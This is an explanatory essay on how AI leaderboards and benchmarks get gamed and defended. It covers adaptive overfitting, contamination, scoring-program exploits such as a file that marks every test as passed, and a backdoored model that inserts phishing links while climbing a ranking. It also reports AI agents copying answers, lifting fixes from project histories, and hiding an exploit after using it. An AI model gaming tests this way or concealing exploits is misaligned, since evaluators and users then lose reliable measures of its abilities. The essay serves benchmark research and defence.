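On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by only about 13%. On a leaderboard that shows every score, 4,000 sheets of random answers would be enough to reach a score of about 71%.

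The guarantee holds against any strategy, including deliberate attacks. But it assumes that the questions are a random sample from the population of interest and that nobody has more than one account. It also covers only the best score so far, so an entrant never finds out how good the other submissions were.

The bound is also very loose. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the fuller version of the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 22 points, which is more than the 11 points the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The experimental results are a better argument for the Ladder. Blum and Hardt attacked a version that sets its own margin by checking whether an improvement exceeds its standard error. The attack inflated the displayed score by no more than the best random answer sheet gained by luck.

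They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder's only change to the final top ten was to swap sixth and eighth place, so it seems to do little harm when nobody is attacking.

Other researchers soon found limits to the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets entrants severely overfit it when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. If someone had 30 accounts, the organiser would therefore need a test about 30 times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the algorithm for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so the organiser doesn't need to know who owns which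 account.

### Rounding, rationing and a final exam

Most organisers use simpler defences. Against the attack with 400 random sheets and 4,000 questions, they compare as follows:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding scores | Little, unless the rounding is coarser than about 1.6 points | Hides real differences between models |
| Two submissions a week | Stretches it over almost four years | Extra accounts get around it |
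| The Ladder | Cuts the gain to roughly that of the luckiest sheet | Hides small improvements; extra accounts weaken it |
| Final ranking on unseen questions | Leaves 57% on the public list but 50% in the final ranking | Works properly only once |

Kaggle uses the last of these, splitting each hidden test into a public part, which determines the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winners. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, Luboš Motl's team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. The team was first on the public list but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

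A leaderboard for language models usually has no closing date, so there is no natural point for a final test on new questions, and the organiser keeps using the same hidden ones. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest built on reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

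Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed the "reusable holdout", a way to reuse hidden data for longer, and analysed it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It compares a model's score on the training data, which the developer already has, with its score on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the software returns only the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ, the model has probably overfitted, and the software returns the hidden score with random noise added.

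Each such warning uses up part of a fixed budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad models the method can handle is at most roughly the square of the number of hidden examples. The method also suits language models poorly, since a developer's training data is usually private and very different from the test data.

### Baidu's thirty accounts

The closest match to a spammer's fake accounts comes from ImageNet, a contest in which software identifies objects in photographs. Its organisers allowed two submissions a week to the test server. In May 2015, ImageNet announced that one group had got around this limit by creating multiple accounts (ImageNet, 2015).

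ImageNet named the Chinese technology company Baidu in a follow-up notice on 2 June. Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

In the organisers' view, this let the team choose the luckiest of many similar models and use test results to decide what to work on next. They ruled that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. The request covered all the contest's tasks because they shared some data.

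Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). ImageNet's test had 100,000 images, so an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If all 200 submissions had been equally good and their errors unrelated, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's models were probably similar to one another, which would make the effect smaller. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lead over Google, but it could explain a good part of it. Nobody can tell how much the team gained from using the results to guide its research.

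The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised to the organisers for exceeding the limit. Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu at first called it an "honest mistake", then dismissed a team leader after finding that he had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless".

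If each account is limited to two submissions a week, someone with 30 accounts can make 60. The attack with 400 random sheets then takes under seven weeks instead of nearly four years.

### Little overfitting in 120 contests

This kind of overfitting is often much smaller in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had overfitted the public questions, their public scores would have been clearly higher than their private ones.

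Scores on the public part of the test were mostly not inflated. In the 34 contests that used simple accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was usually within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, but each had a very small test, a test based on only a few people, or a public part that differed from the private part.

Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, its effects were typically under one point. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, for instance, public scores near the top were about a point too high. A stricter statistical test showed more gaps than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

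*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic, describing public leaderboards as easy to overfit. But some of its examples are contests chosen for having the largest gaps, so they are weak evidence about the typical contest.

Researchers have also built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled pictures. Models did 11–14% worse on the new ImageNet pictures, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes such drops largely to differences between the old and new pictures. The models' ranking barely changed, which *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats as a surprising sign that years of reusing the old test sets had done little damage.

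Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting submissions makes results more reliable. Their data can't show whether it does, because Kaggle limited submissions in all these contests and ranked the winners on unseen data. Entrants therefore gained nothing by inflating their public scores. On a permanent leaderboard, the public score determines the ranking, so developers have more reason to inflate it.

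The small effects could have several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check for clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two more. The first is that different teams' models tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 submissions offer far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to be lucky. The second is that questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes/no questions.

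Bertran and colleagues favour a further explanation, that a successful method usually has a short description. A 20-bit message can specify only about a million different models. On 5,000 test questions, there is less than a 5% chance that any of those models scores more than about 4 points away from its true accuracy. Copying the answers to 5,000 yes/no questions would take 5,000 bits, so a winning method that can be described in a few words can contain little of the answer key.

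### When AI agents do the submitting

Most of this evidence comes from people, who get tired of resubmitting. An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments without a break, so Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents overfit more. They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models on eight datasets, most of which had 5,000 or more hidden examples. The agents made up to several hundred attempts and saw a score after each one.

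The hidden scores stayed close to scores on another dataset that the agents never got feedback from. To test the short-description theory, the researchers summarised each improved method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had only the training data. The new agent matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, and they did as well as before. An organiser might therefore be able to withhold nearly all the information in its scores without slowing honest progress.

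The result changed when the researchers gave the agents the hidden examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, that score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Fresh agents working from a short summary could not reproduce those gains.

Longer searches gave similar results. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's research agents on 30 Kaggle contests for up to 72 hours. When agents measured their own progress, their average result stalled after a day, at about the 57th percentile of human entrants. When the researchers scored every attempt on the same hidden examples, the average rose from the 72nd percentile at 24 hours to the 76th at 72 hours. Choosing the final model with these reused examples worked almost as well as choosing it with fresh ones. The researchers conclude that noisy measurement caused most of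 what earlier studies had called overfitting, but warn that real overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

Results from programming contests are more mixed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions with better public scores. When rescored on private tests, nine of 30 runs had improved, 12 had not changed, and nine had got worse. Most of the losses were small, but three exceeded 200 rating points, and one was nearly 2,000. Each run had only 100 rounds, so overfitting doesn't always take thousands of attempts.

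Hiding the answers still matters a great deal. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, left the answers to a public test where coding agents could read them, then kept asking the agents for a better score. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agents exploited the answers, mostly by copying them or training on them. Stronger models did so more often. Agents in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) stopped memorising answers after the researchers told them there was a separate hidden test.

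Leaderboards for language models are also vulnerable because many publish a score for each task as well as an overall one. A model that is mediocre overall can still set a record in translation, and the developer learns something from that record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that this extra feedback can greatly increase the number of questions an organiser needs. With a few criteria, the number grows with log k, as it would if nobody used earlier scores to choose later submissions. It grows with √k once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k.

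They then attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with a variant of the random-sheet attack. Each submission used a random rule to choose which of two real models would answer each question, and the attacker combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

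The final combination came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with task scores. It never came first on the fresh questions. Requiring a minimum improvement of half a point, as the Ladder would, cut the rate of these false wins on one benchmark to 8% with overall scores, but only to 67% with task scores.

Allouah and Duchi designed these submissions to exploit the leaderboard, and they don't know how often ordinary development has the same effect. Their attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Under ImageNet's limit of two a week, even 2,048 submissions would take almost 20 years, but an automated agent could submit that many quickly if it had no limit or enough accounts.

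## What if a developer trains for the test itself?

A developer that trains its model for a fixed test can raise its score with one submission under its own name. Spam control has no close equivalent. Platforms look for hidden operators, repeated actions and suspicious timing, and such a submission involves none of these. The model's answers are also correct, whereas the posts behind a fake trend misrepresent who is posting. The nearest case on a social platform may be a songwriter who studies which songs people share and writes similar ones, which no platform treats as spam.

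Training for the test can mislead readers. They use the score to judge how well the model would do similar work of their own, but the training may not have made it much better at anything except the test.

### Four ways to prepare

Many recent examples come from SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs in open-source software. An AI agent reads a bug report and writes a fix, and the scoring program runs the project's own tests on the changed code.

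The bugs are old and the fixes are public, so a model's training data may include them. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce original, human-written fixes. Few people would defend deliberately copying a test into the training data. People agree less about accidental contamination, especially about how thoroughly a company must search its data for test questions before it publishes a score.

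A developer can also train on near-copies of test questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, show models a picture of a neon sign and ask for the colour of the third letter of each word. A developer could generate a thousand pictures of other signs and train a model on the same question about each. A search of the training data for the exact test question would find nothing. The model may have learned to read colours off any picture, which is a skill, or it may have learned only this puzzle, in which case its score misleads anyone who takes it as a measure of eyesight. People disagree about how different the training examples must be from the test question, and there is no agreed way to measure the difference.

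Training a model on the skill a test measures is more widely accepted. Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out which noun a pronoun refers to, has its own training set that developers may use. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) call this "training on the test task" in *Leaderboard Incentives* and say that it need not be a sign of wrongdoing. It can still distort a comparison, because a model trained this way may outrank a better one that wasn't.

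The remaining way is to exploit flaws in the scoring program. SWE-bench runs its tests in the same workspace as the submitted fix and accepts the results without checking them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can add a nine-line file that changes every test's recorded result to a pass. The blogger moogician, who is on the Berkeley team behind that paper, writes that in KernelBench, a test of programming for graphics chips, a command that reserves memory without clearing it can return the correct answer the scoring program left there.

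Looking up an answer is harder to judge than those results, which clearly don't show skill. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues recount that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by reading the project's change history and copying the fix. A human programmer who found an existing fix would be doing the job well. Copying one is cheating only if the test is meant to measure repair without outside help, and the rules need to state that. The developer may not have intended the copying, because agents find such shortcuts by themselves. In tests by the evaluator METR, two models from 2025 did so in more than 30% of runs.

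### Climbing thirty places with the answers

In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's rank could improve if its developer trained it on test data. They were considering an attacker who hides harmful behaviour in a model and relies on a high rank to get people to download it. Fake trends in Turkey led people to phishing sites in much the same way.

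They began with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that ranked 59th on the OpenCompass leaderboard. The ranking they used depended on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers downloaded 198 of these questions and trained the model on them, along with 100 examples that taught it to insert a phishing link into summaries of product reviews. After five passes through this material, the model would have ranked 27th, and it inserted the link in 90% of such summaries. Another version, which wrote children's poems with American themes whether or not the user wanted them, would have ranked 39th. On a leaderboard of 208 models for searching documents, the same approach raised a model from 57th to 26th with one hidden behaviour and to 34th with another.

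Suri and colleagues calculated these ranks on their own computers and never submitted the models, to avoid putting malicious software on a real leaderboard. They had to train the models for the hidden behaviour as well as the test, so a developer who wanted only a better rank might gain more. Since the test data are public, a developer can also work out the score needed for a particular place and stop there, which looks less suspicious than a perfect result.

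Ten of the 15 fixed-test leaderboards in the survey published their evaluation data, so developers could have trained on it. One of the ten, MTEB, also accepted scores that developers had calculated themselves.

Training for the test is harder to do successfully when a leaderboard averages many tests. Suppose a model trails the leader by two points on the average of ten tests. To take the lead, its developer would have to gain more than 20 points on one test, or more than ten on each of two. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the problem as a rigged election in which each test is a voter, and calculates the smallest share of the tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first.

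### What the audits of 2026 found

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 28% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of those, or at least 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected working fixes. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks.

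The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), published in July, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too. The pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may have had lenient tests. Others may have required details missing from the task description, which a model is more likely to get right if it has seen the original code.

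OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro just after xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken it. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) relays the complaint that OpenAI was changing the exam because it had lost. But others had found similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests require a particular class name that the task doesn't give. The auditor reported the problem in the test's code repository and got no reply. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

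Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured how much copying mattered. Its researchers built an agent to read the records of test runs, as Hyrax (2026) describes. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved a task in SWE-Bench Pro, it had retrieved the existing fix 63% of the time, mostly from the web. The researchers then blocked the web and the project histories. DoNews' *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”* gives the scores:

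| Model | With access | Without access | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Claude's score fell much less than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, yet it lost only 14 when it could no longer look them up. It seems it could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks anyway, though perhaps partly from memory. Here the shortcut distorted the scores a good deal but didn't change the order of the two models, and Claude's lead was wider without it.

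In the widest audit of scoring flaws, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to study a test's scoring software and then write an attack on it. The attack must follow the test's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run. BenchJack examined ten agent tests, covering coding, websites, desktop software and command-line work, and found 219 separate flaws. It produced working attacks on all ten tests, and on nine of them the attacks scored nearly 100% without solving a single task.

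*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an earlier audit of ten agent tests found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven. In one test, an AI judge made mistakes about whether 45 + 8 equals 63.

BenchJack can also propose repairs and then attack the repaired test. On four tests without fatal design flaws, this cut the share of tasks open to attack from nearly all to under 10%. Two of the tests, WebArena and OSWorld, had no such tasks left within three rounds. However, the same program attacked the tests and checked the repairs, so a better attacker might still succeed where it failed.

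These audits show that cheating would be easy, but they don't measure how wrong real rankings are. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, comes closer to measuring this for SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark with 98 graded tasks. In 25 of them, at least one test depends on a name or file path that the agent cannot infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. The faulty tests favoured agents that reproduced names from the original project. Removing these tests changed scores within individual projects but not the overall ranking. That result covers only one kind of fault in one benchmark, and a developer that had trained on the hidden names would have gained an advantage over the others.

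### Hiding and replacing the questions

No remedy deals with every kind of preparation:

| Remedy | Memorised answers | Practice on similar questions | Scoring flaws and look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Strong while they stay secret | Weak | Weak |
| New questions | Strong at first | Weak | Weak |
| Altered questions | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak |
| Runs by the organiser | None | None | Strong only if well isolated |
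| Inspection of transcripts | Weak | None | Partial |
| Same practice for every model | Weak | Strong in theory | None |

Hiding a test's answers works well as long as they stay hidden. One text-to-speech leaderboard hid its reference recordings, so Suri and colleagues could not train on them, and their altered model fell from 15th to 20th place. They propose dividing a test into three parts. Developers could see a small part but would promise not to train on it, the organiser would keep a second part to check that promise, and most of the test would stay hidden and determine the score.

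The check compares a model's results on the visible part with its results on similar hidden questions. A model that has trained on the visible part should do better there. But if a model gets 80% right and each part has 500 questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about five points. The check would expose wholesale memorising but miss a gain of a point or two, which may be enough to take first place.

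Hidden tests also leak. Repeated scores reveal something about the answers, and an organiser who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the questions there. Hidden tests are harder to audit as well. Outsiders found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read them, whereas faults in a hidden test may go unnoticed for years. Suri and colleagues would give trusted auditors access, which helps if readers trust them too.

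A leaderboard that replaces its questions doesn't have to keep them secret forever. A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. But the new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised the old questions. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 72% on the new set. If comparable models also lose about eight points, the new questions are probably harder. If the others lose only two, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation for most of the drop.

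The organiser also has to keep supplying new questions, and must retest every model to compare old scores with new ones. Replacing questions doesn't fix flaws in the scoring program either. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, but moogician's team rated it a critical risk, along with the other 12 tests the team audited.

### Altered questions and repeated tries

An organiser can easily make a new question by changing an old one. If the original asks how many of seven mugs have no steam rising from them, the variant might show nine mugs. A model that has memorised "four" will fail, while one that can see and count should still succeed. But developers can generate variants too, and training on thousands of them raises the question of near-copies again.

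*Humanity's First Exam*, from Google, groups 544 easy questions into 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family consists of a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the versions of each question. The highest consistency score was 92.4%.

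Requiring several correct answers in a row measures reliability, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. But a lower score under this requirement doesn't prove gaming, because the requirement lowers any imperfect score. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get four answers right in a row only 89% of the time.

Other evidence also suggests that developers did not train for the exam. The researchers wrote new seed questions in May and June 2026 and had not published them, so developers could not have trained on them. The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which selected for questions that are hard for models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. This pattern suggests an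 ordinary weakness in reading pictures.

To detect memorising, an organiser would need to compare a model's scores on old public questions and fresh variants. A model that had memorised the originals would get them right on every try and do much worse on the variants, while an unreliable model would make scattered mistakes on both. Kelly and colleagues have made only about a fifth of their questions public, so comparing scores on the public and private questions later could show whether developers had started training for this exam.

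### Controlling the run and reading the record

If the organiser runs every model itself, developers can't submit invented scores or choose settings that favour their model. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes this approach, with the same setup for all models. But an agent can still find a fix on the web under a uniform setup, and BenchJack's attacks worked through the official procedure.

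The agent's workspace must also be sealed off from the answers. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program it can run but not read. The agent must then write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes the intended setup as having no internet, source code or project history. The original programs are public, so a model may still have seen their code in training. Vetto argues that having seen the code doesn't mean a model can reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. That is plausible, but it is hard to rule out that it helped a particular model.

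Transcripts, the full records of what agents did, are better at exposing look-ups. They show whether an agent opened the project history or changed a test file. They can't show whether a model remembered a fix, because the agent then writes it without looking anything up. They also don't establish what the agent would have scored without help. Cursor learned that only by rerunning the test with access blocked.

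Wang and colleagues also object that inspection starts only after an agent has cheated. It adds to the cost of every run, and the AI systems that do the inspecting are unreliable. Anthropic has documented one model that used an exploit and then deleted it, so an inspector who looked only at the finished work would have missed the exploit.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes making such checks a condition of publishing a ranking. A leaderboard would have to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is especially practical because if two models swap places when the bad tasks are removed, readers know not to rely on their order.

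### Giving every model the same practice

A ban on training for the test would be hard to enforce, since outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on. An organiser could instead give every model the same practice before the test. Chen and colleagues study this remedy, called tune-before-test, in a mathematical game. The organiser first announces how much shared practice it will give. The developers then choose, at the same time, how much extra training to do for the test.

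Each model has an underlying quality. Its score depends on that quality and on the total amount of practice:

score = v(quality, shared practice + developer's extra practice)

The developer's payoff is

payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its extra practice

The competition can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place nothing. Developer A has the better model, but B can overtake it with practice that costs 2. If neither practises, B gains 8 by starting. A can then retake first place with practice that costs less than B's. B's practice now gains it nothing, so B either practises more or stops. If B stops, A no longer needs to practise and stops too, which gives B a reason to start again.

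Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody does extra practice, and that the ranking then follows true quality. It exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking,

cost of just overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for its place

When models have no shared practice and are closely matched, overtaking takes little effort and this condition fails. The game then has no equilibrium, and developers keep trying to overtake one another. The proof does not show that every leaderboard is in this state, because that depends on how much a higher rank is worth.

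Shared practice makes it harder for one developer to overtake another because practice has diminishing returns. Once every model has learned most of what it can from the training set, a developer has to do far more work to gain another point. With enough shared practice, no developer finds the extra work worthwhile.

To estimate the effect, the researchers trained five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, assuming that bigger models were better. Without shared practice, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. The researchers got the second figure by extending a fitted curve to more than a hundred times the number of steps they ran, so the exact number is unreliable, but it suggests that many more steps would be needed.

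The result depends on several assumptions:

- A better model scores higher than a worse one after the same practice, however much that is.
- Practice brings diminishing returns, and a weaker model doesn't find it easier to catch up at higher scores.
- Developers know the quality of one another's models, and all face the same rising costs.
- Scores contain no random error, and the better model wins a tie.

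Memorised answers break the first of these. A weak model that has learned the whole answer key can score 100%, and no amount of shared practice will lift a model that hasn't seen the answers above it. Tune-before-test therefore corrects for practice only if the test questions have stayed out of the training data. It also doesn't fix flaws in the scoring.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes computing time and may make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts. A buyer who plans to use a model as it comes may care more about its score before the extra training. The organiser must also be able to train each model, which is simple when the developer has published the weights. If a model runs only on its owner's servers, the owner would have to offer training as a service or carry out the shared practice itself. The organiser would then have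 to trust the owner to do no more than the agreed amount.

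## Which platform defences carry over to AI leaderboards?

A defence built for a trending list works on a leaderboard only if the conditions it relies on hold there too. Five of them matter most:

| Condition | Trending list | Voted leaderboard | Fixed-test leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there many independent, honest inputs? | Yes, often thousands of posts an hour | Yes, but few from each person | No, the competitor's own model supplies every answer |
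| Does cheating leave a trace of coordination? | Usually, because the posts must come close together | Sometimes, because false votes can be weeks apart | Only if one entrant uses several accounts |
| What does a new identity cost? | As little as 1.3 euro cents | It depends on the login | Little for an account, a lot for a credible company |
| How long does an error last? | Hours | Weeks or months, shrinking as new votes arrive | Until somebody retests the model |
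| Are the actors few and known? | No | The developers are, the voters are not | Mostly yes |

On a trending list or an arena, the operator can compare a suspicious account with many ordinary ones. A fixed test doesn't have this large pool of accounts, so methods that search for unusual accounts are of little use there, except against people who open extra accounts to get more attempts.

Leaderboard operators have more time to correct manipulation than platforms with trending lists do. The typical fake trend in Turkey lasted under two hours, so catching it the next day was too late. An arena's operator who finds false votes after a month can still delete them and recalculate every score. But an undetected error does more damage on a leaderboard, because developers quote their ranks in announcements and buyers may rely on them for months.

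The competitors on a leaderboard are also mostly companies with names and reputations, which makes punishment a more useful threat. Roughly, cheating is worth trying if

gain > chance of detection × loss if detected

An AI company can lose more than a spammer by getting caught. A spammer who loses 200 of the cheapest X accounts is out €2.60, whereas Baidu's team was barred from submitting to ImageNet for a year and its leader lost his job. But if a company thinks it has only a 10% chance of being caught, the loss must be more than ten times the gain to deter it.

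This threat works less well against false votes, because the operator may not know who cast them. Fans, gamblers or a rival could vote for a model without its developer's knowledge. If Arena punished developers for suspicious votes in their favour, a rival could get a model removed by rigging votes for it.

### Defence by defence

| Defence | Voted leaderboard | Fixed-test leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
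| Account filters | **Needs change:** most honest voters have almost no history | **Needs change:** check the organisation, not the account's age |
| Rate limits | **Carries over:** an attacker needs more accounts | **Needs change:** limit each organisation, since Baidu got round a limit per account |
| Lockstep detection | **Needs change:** look for accounts that favour the same model over weeks | **Fails:** training for the test takes only one account |
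| Delayed listing | **Carries over:** few readers need a rank within the hour | **Carries over:** gives the organiser time to inspect the run |
| Rechecking | **Needs change:** recheck the model, since false votes don't disappear | **Carries over:** rerun the released model on new questions |
| Human review | **Fails for votes:** a false vote looks like unusual taste | **Carries over:** reviewers can read transcripts and test the scoring |
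| Hidden detection | **Needs change:** outsiders must still be able to check the ranking | **Needs change:** hide the questions and publish the rules |
| Takedowns | **Carries over:** the operator can delete votes and recalculate | **Carries over:** the organiser can remove scores and bar a named developer |

Account filters can exclude too many people if AI leaderboards copy them directly. X ignores posts from new accounts with few followers, and an arena could similarly ignore anyone who has cast fewer than ten votes. But in the Chatbot Arena data that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used, people cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so at most 35% of voters could have cast ten or more. The filter would remove most voters and keep only the most active. Holding back newcomers' votes until they have voted more would have the same effect, because most never return. Giving those votes somewhat less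 weight would be a milder alternative.

An arena needs to recheck its models rather than its votes. The votes remain, unlike the posts in Turkey that vanished after Twitter had counted them, but the model people voted on may be changed or withdrawn. Arena requires developers to keep a newly launched model accessible for at least 30 days, but a company can alter a model on its own servers without changing its name. The operator could periodically resend the same prompts and compare the new answers with the old ones. The classifiers that let attackers recognise a model could also reveal that it no longer writes like the one people voted on.

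### Counting agreement between people who disagree

All these defences try to find and discard bad inputs. X takes another approach in Community Notes, where users write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts and other users rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking, and Meta has adopted the same core method.

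The software predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = overall level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Positions lie on a line with zero in the middle. The last term raises the predicted rating if a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The software finds the values that best fit all the past ratings, with a penalty for large values, and people who rate notes alike end up close together. It uses no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, stresses that the method doesn't have to sort people into separate groups, unlike an earlier tool.

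X typically requires a helpfulness above 0.40. Suppose 900 raters are at position +1 and 100 are at −1, the overall level is 0.2, and nobody is especially lenient. Ignoring the penalty, two notes would come out like this:

| | Helpful, camp of 900 | Helpful, camp of 100 | Helpful overall | Note's position | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

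Note A would win a simple vote, but the software attributes part of its support to the larger camp's taste and does not publish the note. It does publish Note B. In geometric terms, a note needs high predicted ratings on both sides of the midpoint (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026). Another thousand supporters from the larger camp would not help Note A, which makes the method attractive against organised campaigns.

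An attacker can respond by faking the disagreement. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage attack. The attacker's accounts first rate ordinary notes so that they look like people with opposing views. They then all rate the target note as helpful, and the software counts this as agreement between opposing sides.

To test the first stage, the researchers simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes from X's public data. The accounts spread from −0.4 to 0.4, most of the range of real users. The second stage needed few accounts. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, up to 10.7% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. Preparing nine accounts with 100 ratings each would take 900 ratings, but the accounts could then be used on many notes.

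They also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. In effect, the software arranges a note's ratings by the raters' positions, draws a line through them, and uses the line's height in the middle as the score. A low rating from someone far out on one side can tilt the line in a way that raises this score.

Several of these researchers work on Community Notes at X, which has since deployed countermeasures. The simulation covered only the core formula, but X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and waits for more ratings before settling a note's status, so the real system was probably harder to fool than the 10.7% suggests.

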